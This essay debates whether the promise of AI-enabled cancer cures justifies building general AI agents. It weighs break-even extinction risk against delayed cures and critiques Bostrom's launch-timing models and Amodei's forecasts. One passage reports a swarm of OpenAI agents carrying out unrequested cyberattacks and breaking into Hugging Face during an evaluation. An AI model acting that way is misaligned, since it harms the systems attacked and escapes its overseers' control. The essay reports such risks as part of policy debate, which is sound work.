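Only one benefit on Amodei's list, the doubled lifespan, seems to need general agents, although they could bring several others closer. Whether that is reason enough to build them depends on how dangerous they are and on what people could achieve without them. The argument for going ahead has four premises, which its supporters rarely write out in full:

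1. The cures are possible and very valuable.
2. Without general agents, they would come much later.
3. No safer route would capture most of the gain.
4. The time saved outweighs the added risk.

Together these imply that companies should build general agents soon. The first premise alone implies only that medicine deserves more effort.

### The premises that usually go unstated

In public, people mostly state only the first premise. Demsas collects examples from the US government. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promised that AI would cure cancer, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions. Critics of the argument also want the cures, but they mainly doubt the second and third premises, which connect the cures to one particular kind of AI.

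*The costs of caution*, an online post about the downsides of slowing AI down, defends the second premise. It argues that anyone who thought people might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure soon after AI can do the work of researchers. A reader replied that curing cancer doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that there is a middle ground between developing AI at full speed and stopping.

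They could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose people would need 50 years to find a cure with today's methods, 15 years with specialised tools and better data, and 10 years with general agents. Agents would save 40 years compared with today's methods, but only five compared with specialised tools and better data. The 40 years are a reason to use AI in medicine, but only the five years that agents add can justify their extra risk.

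Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case for tools in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, breadth and intelligence in one system. He wants governments to keep companies from building such systems, partly by limiting computing power. His proposal would allow AlphaFold, which is highly capable but neither broad nor autonomous, and would prohibit Amodei's country of geniuses. Aguirre believes tools under human control could deliver most of what people hope for from AI.

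Medical results so far fit his view fairly well, since general models have helped mostly through their breadth and have needed little autonomy. His case is weaker for gene-editing treatments designed for individual children, which may need more experts than there are. Governments would also find it hard to enforce the line he draws, because a programmer can turn a broad question-answering model into an agent by adding some software. Bengio and colleagues admit this about their own design.

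Javorsky, who works for the same institute, says companies have used the promise of a cancer cure to justify a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an April 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she said that people support this promise by citing the successes of specialised tools built by small companies and universities, such as models that predict toxicity or help surgeons find the edge of a tumour. Her interviewer, Tristan Harris, described the opposing idea of an "invisible graveyard" of patients who die because AI came too late. Anyone who urges caution has to answer for those deaths if the second and third premises are true, but if they are false, the patients may be dying for lack of something else.

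Javorsky also thinks the race takes money from better uses. She points out that companies were expected to spend more than $540 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. The comparison reflects priorities, but it doesn't show that cancer research lost the money. Investors pay for data centres because they expect to sell many kinds of software, and few of them would otherwise have given the money to cancer research.

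### The cost of a five-year delay

The fourth premise weighs the people who would die while waiting against the people whom a hasty launch might kill. If a delay of T years costs L lives a year, it breaks even when it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by

L × T / 8 billion

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If delaying general agents by five years postponed a complete cure by the same amount, 50 million more people would die of cancer, or about 0.6 percent of everyone alive. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so if AI could prevent every death, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3.8 points to be worth it.

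| What a five-year delay postpones | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A complete cure for cancer | 10 million | 0.6 points |
| The same, if specialised tools deliver half the benefit on time | 5 million | 0.3 points |
| An end to all deaths | 60 million | 3.8 points |
| The same, if specialised tools deliver half the benefit on time | 30 million | 1.9 points |
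| The same, if treatments also reach only half the people who need them | 15 million | 0.9 points |

Many AI researchers think the risk is large enough for a delay to pass this test. Demsas cites a 2022 survey in which about half of them gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, although critics criticized its low response rate. If the risk is 10 percent, a five-year delay has to remove a sixteenth of it to make up for the cancer deaths, or three-eighths to make up for all deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should reject the delay in every row of the table, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the deaths.

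Nobody knows how much five years would lower the risk, so the calculation can't say whether to wait. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The cures arrive on schedule. If agents have only an even chance of finding them, the break-even figure halves.
- The treatments reach everyone. Most people with hepatitis C still don't get the pills that would cure them.
- The cures really depend on the delayed system. If specialised tools would find the same cures two years later than agents, even a fifty-year delay in building agents would cost only two years of deaths.
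- Every developer waits. If rivals carry on, the delay may do little to lower the risk.
- All deaths count equally. A cancer patient might gain 15 years from a cure, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. In years of life, the 0.6 points shrink to about 0.2.
- Only deaths among people now alive matter. Counting the pain and disability that cures would prevent strengthens the case for speed, and counting future generations strengthens the case for caution.

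Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has a personal reason to care about these assumptions. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of several cancers. Her mother, who has it too, got breast cancer at 45. Pierson is 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei mentored her when she was a student and helped her enter the field. She still hopes for delays in the kind of AI he wants to build.

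Pierson doubts that such AI would cure cancer soon, because the data are limited and nobody can experiment freely on patients. She adds that scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they already have. She would welcome more powerful systems if a cure for cancer were their only result, but she thinks their other effects are arriving too fast for institutions to handle.

Her example is Fable 5, a Claude model. Anthropic feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked the model from answering most basic questions about biology. For a time, this made a more powerful model less useful for cancer research than its predecessors. A few days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. This is a difficulty for the second premise. If a system is broad enough to help with both cures and weapons,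 unlike a program that only reads mammograms, its developer may have to restrict the medical uses as well.

Pierson's willingness to wait carries weight because waiting could harm her own health. But she doesn't believe a cure is close, so she expects to lose less by waiting than Amodei would estimate. Someone with advanced cancer who did believe a cure was close might reasonably choose differently.

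### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, so he surprised many readers when he argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays are usually a mistake for people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and he objects to comparisons with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical change everyone now alive will eventually die too.

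Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. Bostrom does not claim that a risk of 97 percent is acceptable all things considered, and his later models are more cautious.

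The 97 percent depends almost entirely on stopping ageing, which has the weakest evidence of all the promised benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit on acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. Curing every cancer would add roughly three years, which gives a limit of 7 percent. So people who defend a gamble on superintelligence by citing cancer cures are using an argument that justifies far less risk than the promise of very long life does.

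In his next model, waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The best time to launch, t, is

t = (1/r) × ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety research lowers that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105.

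His value for m₀ overstates the harm of waiting. A death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it also means that 200 million people die every year. At the 170,000 deaths a day he quotes, the actual figure is about 62 million, or 1 in 130. It is lower because most people alive are still far from old age. The decision whether to wait one more year should depend on how many people would die in that year, and putting the actual death rate into the same formula changes the result substantially.

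| Chance that a launch today kills everyone | Best wait at 1 death in 40 a year | Best wait at 1 death in 130 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50 percent | 9 years | 20 years |

At Bostrom's death rate, the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 19 percent. At the actual rate, it is when the risk has fallen to 6 percent, which few people would call safe. The waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. But they are long enough to cast doubt on Bostrom's conclusion that the best delay is usually a few years at most.

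Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the models for ignoring everyone who has not yet been born, although Bostrom's earlier work made future generations central to the debate about extinction. The models also assume that people care mainly about their own long and pleasant lives. Häggström suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention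 consent.

Bostrom concedes part of this. In a discussion of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it could be one of several views within a more complex ethical theory. Including future people doesn't automatically rule out a gamble, either. In Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting exposes humanity to other catastrophes, and Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational. The online post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and treats the replacement of humanity by AI as a disaster for the 8 billion people alive but not for the distant future, because AI could carry civilisation on. That reasoning will not persuade anyone who wants the future to include their own descendants.

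Bostrom's paper also contains a good argument for specialised tools. He writes that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would make people much less likely to die while waiting for it. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent in five years' time. A fifty-year wait would then mean five years at today's risk of death and 45 years at about a tenth of it, which adds up to about the same risk as waiting nine and a half years now. Bostrom doubts that such progress will come quickly, because new medicines need long trials. But in his models the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence launches, even though its medicines would need testing too.

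### Whether to slow down before or after

Even Bostrom favours some delay. He would move quickly until developers can build AGI, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. He thinks a badly designed or early pause could push development into secret projects or become a permanent ban.

Amodei now wants developers to slow down earlier. He still believes, as he wrote in 2024, that most people underestimate both how radical AI's benefits could be and how bad its risks could be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he repeats his forecast about cures and adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that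 building it too fast is reckless. He therefore calls on developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly.

As Puel (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei had written in January that slowing AI development was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

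The attacks are also evidence against pausing only at the end of development. The agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a system can do harm before its developer decides to deploy it. Bostrom assumes in his models that the danger begins at launch. If it begins while researchers are still studying the system, some of the delay has to come earlier.

PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that an extra year or two spent making AI safer could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". To break even, a two-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points if it postpones a cure for cancer and by 1.5 points if it postpones an end to all deaths. If the risk were 4 percent and the delay halved it, the two-point reduction would exceed both figures.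 Amodei's "something" may include much smaller disasters, which would count for less. But anyone who shares his confidence in an extra year or two, and thinks the risk of extinction is more than tiny, should conclude that delaying the cures that long is worthwhile.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. That is a fair criticism of any calculation that treats the risk as fixed, including the ones above. It also means a delay is worth little unless developers use the time to make their systems safer.

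### The forecast as a sales pitch

Amodei's company sells general models, so he profits if people accept the whole argument. Critics emphasized this in November 2026, after the video for investors came out. Marcus compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. Marcus also collected similar comparisons from scientists and journalists. One journalist asked how Amodei's "can" differed from Holmes's, since both seemed to mean that something might one day be possible.

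A jury convicted Holmes of fraud in 2022 because she had misled investors about what her company's technology and business could already do. Amodei, by contrast, is predicting what future AI will do, and he has published his reasons. The video left out the essay's conditions, so it could still mislead investors, but that doesn't make the essay's argument wrong.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, argues in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (2026) that the talk of cures is a "marketing strategy" that hides Amodei's real aim of replacing the human condition with a posthuman one. Torres's main evidence is the passage in Amodei's 2024 essay about giving people full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. But Amodei published that passage openly, in the same essay as the cures, which counts against the claim that he is hiding his aim. Torres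 also quotes a second recent video, in which Amodei says that relegating these diseases to the past might take five, ten or fifteen years, and that he doesn't know exactly. That forecast is more cautious than the one in the investors' video.

The investors' video was a mistake by the standard Amodei himself had set at the start of *Machines of Loving Grace*. He explained there that he had seldom written about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and partly because he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments. He also disliked hearing company leaders talk as if they were prophets.

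His history suggests that money is not his only motive. By his own account, he began as a biologist who hoped to treat the diseases that had affected his family, and moved into AI in 2014, years before he co-founded Anthropic. His call for a slowdown could also reduce the company's revenue, although a slowdown might help Anthropic if it slowed competitors more than Anthropic itself. People on the other side have interests too. Javorsky and Aguirre work for a campaigning organisation, and drug company executives might not welcome the idea that an AI company could do much of their work.

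A person's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. If Amodei would have predicted cures with or without good evidence, his prediction is almost no evidence for them, but it doesn't make them less likely. Scientists can check his claims about imatinib, clinical trials and the history of CRISPR without trusting him.

Self-interest is more likely to affect what a company leaves out. A company that sells general models has good reason to look for diseases they might cure, but little reason to ask whether a specialised tool, a shared database or a better trial endpoint would do nearly as well. The third premise therefore most needs testing by people who don't sell general models.
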